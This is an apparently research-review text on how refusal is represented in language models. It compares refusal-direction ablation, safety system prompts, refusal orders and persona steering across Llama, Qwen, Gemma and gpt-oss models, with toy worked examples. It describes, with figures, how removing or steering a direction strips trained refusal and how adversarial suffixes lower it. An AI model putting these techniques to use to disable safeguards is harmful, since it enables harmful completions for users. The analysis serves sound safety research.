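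Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers release checkpoints from throughout training. He computed a direction from the base model using the same contrast he used for the chat model, and the cosine between the two directions was only 0.155. This is above chance, since 95% of comparable unrelated directions had cosines below 0.070. But it suggests that most of the refusal direction formed during post-training.

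Both results can be right because they measure different things. Suppose harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by (1, 6, 0) in a base model, and the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0, 0). The cosine between them is only 0.16, yet harmful prompts still score higher along the refusal direction. A base model can therefore contain some of the signal that refusal later uses, while distinguishing harmful prompts mostly along other directions.

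Reblitz-Richardson also ablated the refusal direction in the chat version of OLMo-3. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on a test of moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 versus 0.75). The model's general moral judgement therefore does not seem to depend on this direction. But the model refused only 25% of the time to begin with, so this is a less demanding test of ablation than the ones in Llama 3.

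### What else ablation changes

Arditi and colleagues also checked whether removing the direction damaged other abilities, using versions of the models with the ablation built permanently into their weights. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the other models' scores changed about as little. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

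Scores on TruthfulQA, however, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all thirteen models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the intact Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the altered version suggested reasons for official secrecy. Disputing a premise is not the same as refusing a request, so the direction seems to affect a somewhat wider range of cautious behaviour than refusal.

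Ablation has small side effects partly because it hardly changes the model's activations on harmless requests. Suppose the average component along the direction is 3 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Ablation sets both to 0. Subtracting the difference in means, which is 4, lowers the harmful average to −1 and the harmless average to −5, a value that would rarely occur without the intervention. In Llama 3 8B, subtraction reduced refusals as much as ablation did, but it raised the model's prediction error on its own replies to ordinary instructions from 0.195 to 0.441. Ablation raised that error only to 0.213.

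*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports a larger effect on harder tests. Ablation generally lowered the scores of four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning problems. The directions came from tokens in the chain of thought. The models, the tests and the source of the directions all differ from those of Arditi and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the larger effect.

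None of the benchmarks that Arditi and colleagues ran measured whether a model obeys rules in its prompt. They ran the standard tests without chat templates, so those tests contained no system prompts. A few sample replies suggest that the altered models still followed ordinary instructions. Llama 3 8B, for instance, wrote a one-sentence summary when asked for one. But these samples are too few to show how ablation affects rules that limit what a model may do.

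Because of this omission, a safety prompt that stopped working after ablation would not show whether the prompt had acted through the refusal direction or ablation had made the model worse at following instructions of every kind. Testing the model on rules unrelated to harm, before and after ablation, would help to separate these explanations. IFEval, as *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes it, contains 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) uses a version that places each of five constraints, such as using no commas, in the system prompt and combines them with 100 neutral questions.

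### Two vectors called the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues removed one vector, and Zheng and colleagues used another to describe safety prompts. The two groups constructed their vectors differently at nearly every step.

| | Vector used for ablation (Arditi) | Vector used to map safety prompts (Zheng) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is based on | Average for harmful instructions minus average for harmless ones | Regression on how often the model refused each question |
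| Layer | Below 80% of the model's depth | Top layer |
| Token | A template token after the instruction | Last input token |
| Space | Full residual stream | A few principal components |
| System prompt in the data | None | A safety prompt in three of the four conditions |
| Intervention | Ablation and addition | Training soft prompts |

The most important difference is in the first row. Zheng and colleagues fitted one direction to harmfulness and another to refusal rates, and reported that safety prompts push activations along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues also contrasted harmful with harmless requests to find their "refusal direction", so by construction it is closer to the earlier harmfulness direction than to the one Zheng and colleagues fitted to refusal rates. Arditi and colleagues cite the earlier paper as arguing that harmfulness and refusal are distinct, on the grounds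 that safety prompts shift activations in a separate direction.

The difference in depth also makes the vectors hard to compare directly. One can express Zheng and colleagues' vector in the full residual stream and take its cosine with a vector from a middle layer, but a low cosine would not show that the mechanisms were separate, because a network can represent the same information along different directions at different depths. The only model in both papers is Llama 2 7B, which gave no harmful answers even without a safety prompt.

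Some evidence suggests that text in the context can act through the vector Arditi and colleagues found. In Qwen 1.8B, they appended an adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. The cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The heads that contributed most to the direction now attended to the suffix instead of the harmful instruction. If a suffix can lower the component along this direction, a safety prompt might be able to raise it. However, this was a single suffix in one small model, and attackers had optimised it to defeat refusal, whereas nobody optimises an ordinary safety prompt for its effect on refusal.

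### Why the findings do not combine into a proof

The refusal direction that trained refusal depends on can be a different vector from the one that safety prompts push activations along, as the three-dimensional example shows when extended to two layers. If the vectors differ, we can't conclude that prompts work through the same mechanism as training.

The middle layer now holds the three coordinates. The top layer adds the first and third to get the refusal score, and the threshold is still 1.5. Harmful requests give (3, 1, 0) and harmless ones give (−1, 1, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 0, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0, 0). A safety prompt adds (0, 0, 2) to every request.

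| Request and intervention | Middle layer | Refusal score at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 (complies) |
| Harmless, difference in means added | (3, 1, 0) | 3 (refuses) |
| Harmless, safety prompt | (−1, 1, 2) | 1 (complies) |
| Harmful | (3, 1, 0) | 3 (refuses) |
| Harmful, safety prompt | (3, 1, 2) | 5 (refuses) |
| Harmful, r̂ ablated | (0, 1, 0) | 0 (complies) |
| Harmful, r̂ ablated, safety prompt | (0, 1, 2) | 2 (refuses) |

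In this model too, ablating r̂ removes trained refusal, and adding the difference in means makes the model refuse a harmless request. At the top layer, the safety prompt moves every request toward refusal. In the middle layer, however, the shift it causes is at right angles to r̂, and the prompt still causes a refusal after r̂ is ablated.

Suppose instead that the prompt adds (2, 0, 0). All the scores without ablation stay the same, but with r̂ ablated, the harmful request scores 0 and the model complies with or without the prompt. Here the prompt works entirely through r̂. The experiments in the two papers could give the same results in either case.

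The missing measurement is the prompt's shift along the vector that controls trained refusal, in the same model and at the same layer and token. Researchers would first estimate r̂ from requests without a system prompt. They would then run harmful requests with and without a safety prompt and compute:

p = mean(x | harmful, prompt) − mean(x | harmful, no prompt)

alignment = r̂ᵀp / ‖p‖

In the example, the alignment is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. In a real model, part of p would come from having any system prompt, so the experiment would also need a neutral prompt of similar length. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses a similar design to compare, layer by layer, the shifts for refusals due to missing knowledge with those for safety refusals. It uses matched controls to check how much of the similarity comes from the prompts'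 shared structure.

Researchers would also need to know what counts as a high cosine. *RAS* (2026) reports that refusal directions estimated from five different prompt sets in a Llama model had an average cosine of 0.94 with one another, so even two estimates of the same direction do not match perfectly. Chance alone can also produce fairly high cosines. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the template token just before the reply vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In three of his models, the cosine between two directions at that token had to exceed 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model, to be higher than 95% of chance results. A cosine of 0.3 between a safety prompt's shift and the refusal direction could therefore easily be a coincidence at that token, though it would be striking in a space with thousands of equally used dimensions.

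Even a cosine near 1 would show only that the two directions are aligned. Testing whether the safety prompt works through r̂ would still require the mediation experiment, which adds the prompt but holds the component along r̂ at its value without the prompt. The experiment must use a model that answers some harmful requests when it has no safety prompt.

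## Safety prompts in models whose refusal direction has been removed

Arditi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether safety prompts depend on the refusal direction. They removed the refusal direction from models, gave the models harmful requests with and without a safety prompt, and counted the harmful completions. They mainly wanted to compare how well ablation and other attacks defeat refusal, so they report these results in only one table and part of an appendix.

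### Attack success with and without the prompt

Arditi and colleagues tested Meta's default safety prompt for Llama 2 on three Llama 2 models and two Qwen models, all with the refusal direction removed. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model, direction removed | No system prompt | Llama 2 default prompt | Harmful completions prevented |
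|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | 72% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | 89% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | 93% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 75.5% | None |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 78.0% | None |

The last column is the fall in attack success rate with the safety prompt, divided by the rate without it. For Llama 2 7B, this is (79.9 − 22.6) / 79.9, or 72%. The prompt reduced the number of requests that received harmful completions from 127 to 36 out of 159.

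The Llama 2 prompt's measured effect on the Qwen models depends on the baseline. Qwen models have their own minimal system prompt, and with it attack success was 79.2% in the 7B model and 84.3% in the 14B model. Compared with these rates, the Llama 2 prompt prevented 5% and 7% of harmful completions. Both conditions include a system prompt, so the difference comes from what the prompts contain. The 7B model gave one more harmful completion with the Llama 2 prompt than with no system prompt, and the 14B model gave five more. Differences this small could be noise, since a rate of 75% on 159 requests has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points.

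Arditi and colleagues also compared the ablated Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B models under 12 system prompt conditions, including no prompt and an empty prompt. Attack success averaged 30.0% in Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% in Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). If the no-prompt condition is the one that gave 79.9% in Llama 2, the other eleven averaged about 25%, still with a standard deviation of around 18 points. The wording of the prompt therefore made a large difference in Llama 2 but little difference in Qwen.

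### What the Llama 2 results rule out

Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction r̂ to zero at every layer and token, with or without a safety prompt. The prompt still made a difference in the three ablated Llama 2 models, so its effect there came through something other than r̂. This is stronger evidence that safety prompts don't work only through r̂ than the fine-tuning experiment of Lyu and colleagues, where the prompt may just have pushed a weakened refusal mechanism back over its threshold.

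The results don't show whether the mechanisms are fully separate or partly shared. Arditi and colleagues tested the unaltered models only with their default prompts. The prompt's full effect couldn't be measured in unaltered Llama 2 models anyway, because they refuse too many direct requests.

The 72% does not measure the share of the prompt's effect that bypasses the refusal direction. In the three-dimensional example with two active coordinates, half of the prompt's effect goes through r̂, but the other half is enough to cause a refusal after ablation, so the prompt would prevent 100% of harmful completions.

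The Qwen results match the prediction for a shared mechanism, but they would look the same if the prompt had not worked in Qwen even before the refusal direction was removed.

### Following the prompt as an ordinary instruction

One explanation for the Llama 2 results is that an ablated model follows the safety prompt as it would any other instruction. It would decline to help because the prompt tells it to, just as it would talk like a pirate if told to.

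For a safety prompt to work after ablation, the model must still be able to tell which requests the prompt's rule covers, and it probably can. In Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction whose average cosine with their refusal direction was about 0.1. Removing a direction with that cosine takes away only about 1% of the squared length of the harmfulness vector (0.1² = 0.01). Their refusal direction is not exactly the vector that Arditi and colleagues removed, but Reblitz-Richardson found that ablation left a different model's moral judgement almost unchanged, which also suggests that the ability survives.

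The pattern across model sizes also fits this explanation. The prompt prevented a greater share of harmful completions in the larger models, which usually follow instructions better. However, ablation was also less effective in the larger models. Without any prompt, the 13B model gave no harmful completion for 39% of requests and the 70B model for 37%, compared with 20% for the 7B model. The larger models may have kept more of their trained refusal, which the prompt could then reinforce.

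Leftover refusal can't explain the difference between Llama 2 and Qwen, though. Without a safety prompt, the ablated Qwen models gave no harmful completion to about 25% of requests, a larger share than for Llama 2 7B, and adding the safety prompt still had no effect.

If the ordinary-instruction explanation is right, ablated models should also keep obeying prompt rules that have nothing to do with harm. Researchers cannot test this with harmful requests alone.

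### A refusal vector estimated without a system prompt

Another possibility is that Arditi and colleagues removed only part of the refusal mechanism. They estimated each vector from requests without a system prompt, so it would miss any refusal direction that is active mainly when a safety prompt is present. If the prompt acts through such a direction, safety prompts and trained refusals would share more of the mechanism than the ablation result suggests.

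Researchers could test this by estimating the vector again with the safety prompt in front of both harmful and harmless requests. To illustrate how to interpret the outcome, suppose that in the three-dimensional example later layers sum the first and third coordinates, harmful requests give (3, 1, 0), harmless ones give (−1, 1, 0), and the safety prompt adds (0, 0, 2).

| What the prompt shifts | New difference in means | Harmful request with prompt, after ablating the new direction | Refusal score |
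|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | 2 (refuses) |
| Only harmful requests | (4, 0, 2) | (−0.2, 1, 0.4) | 0.2 (complies) |

If the prompt shifts every request equally, the shift cancels in the subtraction, so the new vector is the same as the old one and the prompt still works after ablation. If the prompt shifts only harmful requests, the new vector includes part of the shift, and ablating it stops the prompt from working. A prompt that still works after ablation could therefore be using a separate mechanism or just making the model more cautious about everything. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts shifted both harmful and harmless questions, the harmful ones most clearly, so the new vector would probably capture some of the shift.

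Some evidence suggests that a vector estimated from one kind of refusal misses others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after a direction derived from safety refusals was ablated, models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete questions. Ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of 11 sets of refused prompts reduced refusals much more broadly. The paper compares refusals given for different reasons, rather than trained and prompted refusals of the same harmful request, so it shows only that a narrow sample can produce an incomplete vector.

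*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* offers a closer parallel, because its two directions differ in whether the model had already written text that could affect its decision. In each of four reasoning models, the researchers estimated one direction from the template tokens before the chain of thought and another from the chain of thought itself. The intact DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused 38.7% of 487 test requests. Ablating the first direction lowered this to 10.1%, while ablating the second lowered it to 0.4%.

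The gap was wider on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for a full harmful answer, the model averaged 0.29 after the first ablation and 0.89 after the second. Removing a direction estimated before the relevant text appears can therefore leave intact refusals that depend on that text. But the two directions also came from different layers, which may explain part of the gap. This is not a general rule either, since the two directions worked about equally well in the other three models.

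A safety prompt can also change the direction found by a difference in means, at least in some "uncensored" models. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes an edit that, unlike ablation, strengthens refusal in existing models. The researchers applied it to "uncensored" models from the Dolphin series, with and without a safety prompt. In one built on Qwen 2.5 3B, activations for harmful and harmless requests overlapped considerably without the prompt, which made it harder to find a direction that separated them. In another, built on Llama 3.1 8B, the edit raised refusals by 11.1% less without the prompt.

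### Safe replies that are not refusals

Attack success counts only harmful completions, so a drop in it doesn't show that the model refused. A Llama 2 model with the safety prompt might decline the request, give general advice about the topic, or answer a harmless version of the question, and all three count as safe. If replies of the last two kinds replaced many of the harmful completions, the prompt would be producing a different behaviour from trained refusal, and a different mechanism would be less surprising.

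Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, show how far the form of a reply can come apart from its substance. They looked for individual neurons in the MLPs that affect whether a reply opens like a refusal. Before choosing the first word, a model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. They averaged the logits of words that typically open refusals, such as "Sorry", and subtracted the average for words that typically open compliant replies, such as "Sure":

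F = mean logit of refusal words − mean logit of compliance words

A positive F predicts a refusal, and across three model families its sign matched the actual reply on 94–100% of harmful prompts.

To find the neurons behind F, they ran each harmful request twice, once as written and once with the spelling of its key words disturbed so that the model was less likely to recognise them. They then scored each neuron n:

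Iₙ = cₙ × Δaₙ

Here cₙ is how strongly the neuron's output pushes F up or down, as determined by the model's weights, and Δaₙ is how much its activation changed between the two runs. If a neuron has a c of 0.5 and its activation falls by 2 when the words are misspelled, its score is −1, so it accounts for about one unit of the fall in F. A neuron scores zero if the misspelling doesn't change its activation or if its output doesn't affect the opening word. The formula assumes that the neurons' contributions add up. In tests on pairs of neurons in Qwen3 4B, combined effects differed from the sum of the separate effects by about 2%.

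Liu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.014% of the total. On 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 80% of the replies changed format, but only three were harmful, and those three contained disclaimers. The neurons influenced the kind of refusal the model wrote but had almost no effect on whether it refused. Someone who checked only the opening words of the replies could have concluded that disabling the neurons had removed refusal.

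Disabling 50 neurons differs from directional ablation because it removes only what those neurons write, while attention heads and other neurons can still write to the refusal direction. Directional ablation removes the component along r̂ no matter what wrote it, and it did produce harmful completions. We therefore can't infer from the neuron experiment what the ablated Llama 2 models generated when they had a safety prompt. The experiment does show that a test of prompts after ablation should record both whether the reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

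Searching for stock phrases can miss many refusals. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled 50 replies from a reasoning model by hand and used the labels to test two automatic methods. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" found 36% of the refusals, and a safety classifier identified 84%. The attack success rates in the HarmBench experiment don't depend on stock phrases, so the fall in Llama 2's harmful completions is real, but it is unknown how much of that fall consists of refusals.

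### Why the Qwen models hardly responded

The simplest explanation for the Qwen results is that system prompts of any kind have little effect on these models. The small spread across 12 conditions supports this explanation. Meta also wrote the default prompt for its own models, and in Qwen that prompt replaced the one that came with the model.

Qwen 14B was still somewhat affected by its system prompt, however. It gave harmful completions to 119 of the 159 requests with no system prompt, 134 with its own minimal prompt, and 124 with the Llama 2 prompt. Perhaps any system prompt makes the ablated model a little more willing to answer, and the safety rule in the Llama 2 prompt reverses some of that increase. With so few requests this is a guess, but comparing a safety prompt with no prompt can mix these two effects.

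Ablation might also have made Qwen worse at following its system prompt. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary and abliterated models from two families on a decision task that contained nothing to refuse, and the ordinary models never refused in 10,800 decisions. Abliteration still shifted optimism in the same direction in both families, while the same removal method raised expressed confidence in one family and lowered it in the other. Removing a refusal direction can therefore have side effects that depend on the model, and weaker obedience to system prompts could be one of them.

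A fourth possibility is that the two families produce refusals differently. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen models concentrate the signal for refusal in the MLPs, while Llama models spread it across the connections that carry earlier layers' output forward. Disabling the selected neurons reduced F by 61% in a Qwen model but had no effect in a Gemma model. If refusal in Qwen passes through a bottleneck, a safety prompt might have to act through it too, whereas the prompt would have more routes in Llama. Both sets of results could then be correct, and safety prompts would depend on the refusal direction in Qwen but not in Llama 2. However, Liu and colleagues studied newer Qwen models and measured the signal only near the output, so the bottleneck may not exist in the models that Arditi and colleagues altered.

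Testing the intact Qwen models with and without the safety prompt, on requests they sometimes answer, would help separate these explanations. If the prompt has little effect on the intact models too, the result after ablation is not evidence for or against a shared mechanism. If the prompt works well in the intact models but fails after ablation, either it depended on the refusal direction or ablation damaged instruction-following in general.

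### Comparisons missing from the experiment

The Llama 2 result would be easier to interpret alongside a test with a neutral system prompt, which is needed here for the same reason as in measurements of alignment. Removing a random direction would also help, by checking whether altering Llama 2 in any way makes it unusually sensitive to its system prompt.

Testing harmless requests would be just as useful. In the three-dimensional example, only the refusal direction distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Once it is removed, a prompt that adds (0, 0, 2) to every request gives them all a score of 2, and the model refuses them all. A real model has other ways to detect harm, so it might not refuse everything. If ablated Llama 2 models with a safety prompt also refused many harmless requests, that would suggest that the prompt made them more likely to refuse requests in general. If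 they refused only the harmful ones, they would have to be applying the prompt's rule with some ability to tell which requests it covers.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) gives each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after abliteration, and another language model judges whether each reply is a refusal. To check these judgments, two people labelled 200 replies and agreed on 195. Running every request a second time with a safety prompt would fill all four cells of the table of predictions for both kinds of request.

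A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeats the safety-prompt comparison in newer open models after directional ablation, though one may exist. For now, the evidence comes from a single paper on models released in 2023, which did not reason before they answered.

### Models that cite the rule while reasoning

A trained refusal is harder to distinguish from a rule in the prompt in reasoning models. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b to recall its safety policies and reason about them in the chain of thought. When the intact model receives a harmful request, it may write that a policy forbids the content and then refuse. The rule comes from training, but once the model writes it down, it is text in the context, like a sentence in a safety prompt.

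*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that ablation nearly eliminated these refusals. On the 487 test requests, gpt-oss-20b refused 93.4% of the time before ablation, 3.5% after ablation of the direction estimated from its reasoning, and 7.0% after ablation of the direction estimated from the tokens before the reasoning. The second ablation damaged the model badly. On the 24 requests that every model normally refused, 39.9% of its runs never finished, compared with 2.4% before ablation, and some turned into loops or gibberish.

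In the paper's two sample traces, the intact model cites the policy both times, while the model without its refusal direction doesn't cite it in either. The ablated model still notes that it should be careful, but then looks for an innocent reading of the request. If these traces are typical, ablation works mostly by keeping the rule out of the chain of thought, not by making the model ignore a rule it has just quoted. That would be little evidence of what happens when a developer has already put a rule in the chain of thought.

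Yang and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of text already in the context. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused, steered the model away from refusal by subtracting a difference-in-means vector at one layer, and varied the chain of thought.

| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
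| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering produced compliance with 39% of requests, compared with 70% when there was no reasoning. The reasoning therefore prevented 44% of the completions that steering would otherwise have produced. When a similar vector was estimated at the end of the reasoning, steering with it raised compliance only to 43% with the original reasoning in place. Reasoning that supports refusal can evidently keep a model refusing even while an intervention pushes its activations toward compliance. Reasoning can also lead a model to comply. When the unsteered model was given reasoning from a steered run, it complied with almost half of the requests (last row).

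This resembles the result in Llama 2, where text in the context also prevented harmful completions after an intervention against refusal. The resemblance is limited, because subtracting a vector at one layer doesn't remove the direction, so the original reasoning might have restored part of the component along it. The reasoning is also the model's own and often leads to a decision to refuse, and continuing from there is easier than obeying a rule that somebody else wrote. Deleting the reasoning also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, which could itself have changed how often it complied.

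A real safety prompt has a large effect on gpt-oss-20b when the model's refusal direction is intact. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the model on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when it combines information from a long text. A system prompt asking the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information raised the share of safe replies from 68% to 97%. The share also rose in two of OpenAI's closed models, from 20% to 76% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% in GPT-5.2. The prompt also raised gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate on benign requests from 4.7% to 11.7%.

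These requests avoid the main weakness of the Llama 2 experiment, because the intact model gives unsafe replies to 32% of them, so a prompt can measurably reduce that rate. Nobody has reported the same test on gpt-oss-20b after ablation, but the existing figures can help interpret one. The prompt lowered unsafe replies from 32% to 3%, a fall of about 2.7 in log-odds. Suppose ablation raised the rate without a prompt to 90%. If the prompt acted entirely outside the refusal direction and shifted the log-odds by the same amount, it would lower the rate to about 37%. If the rate stayed at 90%, the prompt would depend completely on the direction. A rate in between would suggest that the two safeguards partly share a mechanism.

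## System prompts that order refusal or set a character

With a safety prompt, the model must work out which requests are harmful. Other system prompts affect refusal without requiring that judgment. Some order the model to refuse every request, while others give it a character, such as an expert who answers every question in full. Researchers have used both kinds in experiments on refusal directions.

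### Choosing a direction without reading the reply

Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions by measuring how likely a reply was to open with a refusal word. This doesn't work for a model that refuses everything, because harmful and harmless requests then get the same opening. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) developed *COSMIC*, which compares activations instead and is meant to work even on a model whose replies don't reflect how safe it is.

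The candidates are again differences in means between harmful and harmless requests, at every layer and at each of the last five template tokens. For each candidate, the researchers compute four average activations: a for harmless requests, a₊ for harmless requests with the candidate added, b for harmful requests, and b₋ for harmful requests with the candidate ablated. They choose the candidate with the highest score:

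score = cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

A candidate scores high when adding it makes harmless requests resemble harmful ones inside the network and ablating it makes harmful requests resemble harmless ones. The comparison uses the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests are least similar.

In the three-dimensional example, harmful requests give the activation (3, 1, 0) and harmless ones give (−1, 1, 0). Adding the candidate (4, 0, 0) to the harmless activation produces the harmful one, so the first cosine is 1. Ablating the candidate from the harmful activation gives (0, 1, 0), whose cosine with the harmless one is 0.71, for a total of 1.71. An irrelevant candidate, (0, 0, 4), scores −0.60, so the method picks the right vector without using any text the model generates.

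### Directions found under a refusal order

Siu and colleagues then gave six models a system prompt ordering them to answer everything with "I can't fulfill that request", even a question about the three primary colours. In one setting, the prompt was present only while the researchers chose among candidate directions, and in the other it was also present while they computed the candidates. They always tested the chosen direction without the prompt, on 512 harmful requests, so the results measure control over trained refusal. The table gives attack success rates after directional ablation. The rates for directions found without the prompt are calculated from the differences that Siu and colleagues report.

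| Model | No refusal order | Order present during choice only | Order present during computation and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 83% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 63% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88% | 89% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 90% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 46% | 38% |

When the order was present only while the method chose the vector, the results hardly changed, mostly because the method chose exactly the same vector as before in four of the six models. Siu and colleagues also tried a variant of ablation that sets the component along the direction to its average on harmless requests instead of to zero, and the method then chose the same vector in all six. Harmful and harmless requests must therefore still produce different activations even when the model gives both the same reply.

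Computing the vector with the order present had mixed results. Qwen 2.5 72B offers the cleanest comparison because the method chose the same layer and token in both settings with the order. The two vectors therefore differ only in whether the order was present when the researchers computed them. Ablating the vector computed without the order gave 89% attack success, compared with 17% for the one computed with it. Adding the vector computed without the order made the model refuse 63% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for the other. In Llama 3.1 70B, where the layer and token also matched, attack success was 83% for the vector computed without the order and 78% for the one computed with it. The order evidently changed how harmful requests differ from harmless ones at that layer and token much more in Qwen than in Llama.

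The improvement in Llama 3.1 8B is less informative than it looks, because with the variant of ablation, computing the vector under the order to refuse lowered attack success in this model from 84% to 43%. The results for Gemma 2 27B are hard to use because ordinary ablation failed in that model even without the order.

### Why these results do not show how the order works

These successes show that researchers can still find a direction that controls trained refusal when a prompt dictates the output. But they compute the direction as a difference in means, which cancels any effect the prompt has equally on all requests, so we can't conclude from these results that the prompt acts through it.

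Suppose the order adds (4, 0, 0) to every request, so harmful requests give (7, 1, 0) and harmless ones give (3, 1, 0). If it adds (0, 0, 4) instead, they give (3, 1, 4) and (−1, 1, 4). In both cases, the difference in means is (4, 0, 0), and a model that sums the first and third coordinates refuses every request. But the order acts entirely through r̂ in the first case and not at all through r̂ in the second.

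The failure in Qwen 2.5 72B is also ambiguous. The order could push all requests to the same high value along r̂, which would shrink the difference between harmful and harmless requests and degrade the vector. That would suggest that the order acts through r̂. But the vector could also degrade because the model assesses requests less thoroughly when it has to refuse them all.

An order of this kind may work without the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence on request after ablation, and giving a dictated sentence is more like repeating text than judging a request. A direct test would ablate the direction while the order is in place and check whether the model still gives the dictated reply. The selection step already involves this ablation, but it uses only the resulting activations, not the replies.

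### Steering a model toward compliance

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied character in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used contrasting system prompts only to build a "compliant" vector. Eight prompts told the model to answer directly and in full, and eight told it to be evasive, withhold information or refuse. The vector is the average activation under the first eight minus the average under the other eight. In the tests, the system prompt was always "You are a helpful assistant", and they changed the model's character by adding the compliant vector at layer 20.

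The compliant vector provides something close to the missing measurement of how a prompt's shift aligns with the direction for trained refusal. At layer 20, its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The reverse shift, from the compliant prompts to the evasive ones, therefore has cosines of 0.18 and 0.28 with the refusal direction.

These cosines are larger than those with a random vector, which were below 0.05 in magnitude. But they are well within the range that Reblitz-Richardson attributed to chance at the token just before the reply, where Zhong and Li also took their measurements. He studied other models, so his thresholds may not apply exactly. Even if the alignment is real, the refusal direction accounts for only about 3% of the shift's squared length in Llama and 8% in Qwen.

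The comparison is also an imperfect measure of safety prompts. It compares evasive prompts with compliant ones, whereas a study of safety prompts would compare a safety prompt with a neutral one. Most of the evasive prompts concern withholding information in general, not refusing harmful requests.

Zhong and Li tested the steered models on 313 harmful requests and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In some runs they also added the refusal direction at layer 14, at layer 22, or at layers 22 and 24. In others they removed the compliant direction at a single layer.

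| Intervention | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
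| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Steering nearly eliminated refusals in Llama, but only 42% of its replies were harmful. Zhong and Li class another 56% as "degenerate", meaning they contain no refusal phrase and the automatic judges did not find them harmful. Some of these may be sensible, safe answers. The steered model answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently, and 26% of the unsteered Qwen model's replies to harmful requests also fell into this category.

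### Whether character comes before refusal

Zhong and Li argue that a model computes a refusal signal in earlier layers, and that its character then determines, in later layers, whether this signal affects the reply. Their paper's title suggests that the model settles its character before its refusals, but refusal comes second only in the sense that the model expresses it later.

They consider the removal of the compliant direction their strongest evidence, since removing a random direction had no effect. The near-complete recovery at layer 20 is less impressive than it appears, however, because Zhong and Li removed the direction at the same layer where they had just added it. Let h be the activation, d̂ the compliant direction and c the strength of the steering. Adding and then removing gives:

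(h + c d̂) − d̂ d̂ᵀ(h + c d̂) = h − d̂ d̂ᵀh

The steering strength c cancels out, so the result shows only that Llama still refuses when its ordinary activations lose their component along the compliant direction. Removing that component at layer 18 was bound to fail because it happened before the steering.

Removal at layers 22 and 24 is more informative. Removal at layer 24 restored fewer refusals than at layer 22, presumably because the layers in between had already used the added vector. This shows the steering takes effect soon after layer 20, but that may just reflect where Zhong and Li added the vector. Steering at several layers would help show where character normally affects refusal.

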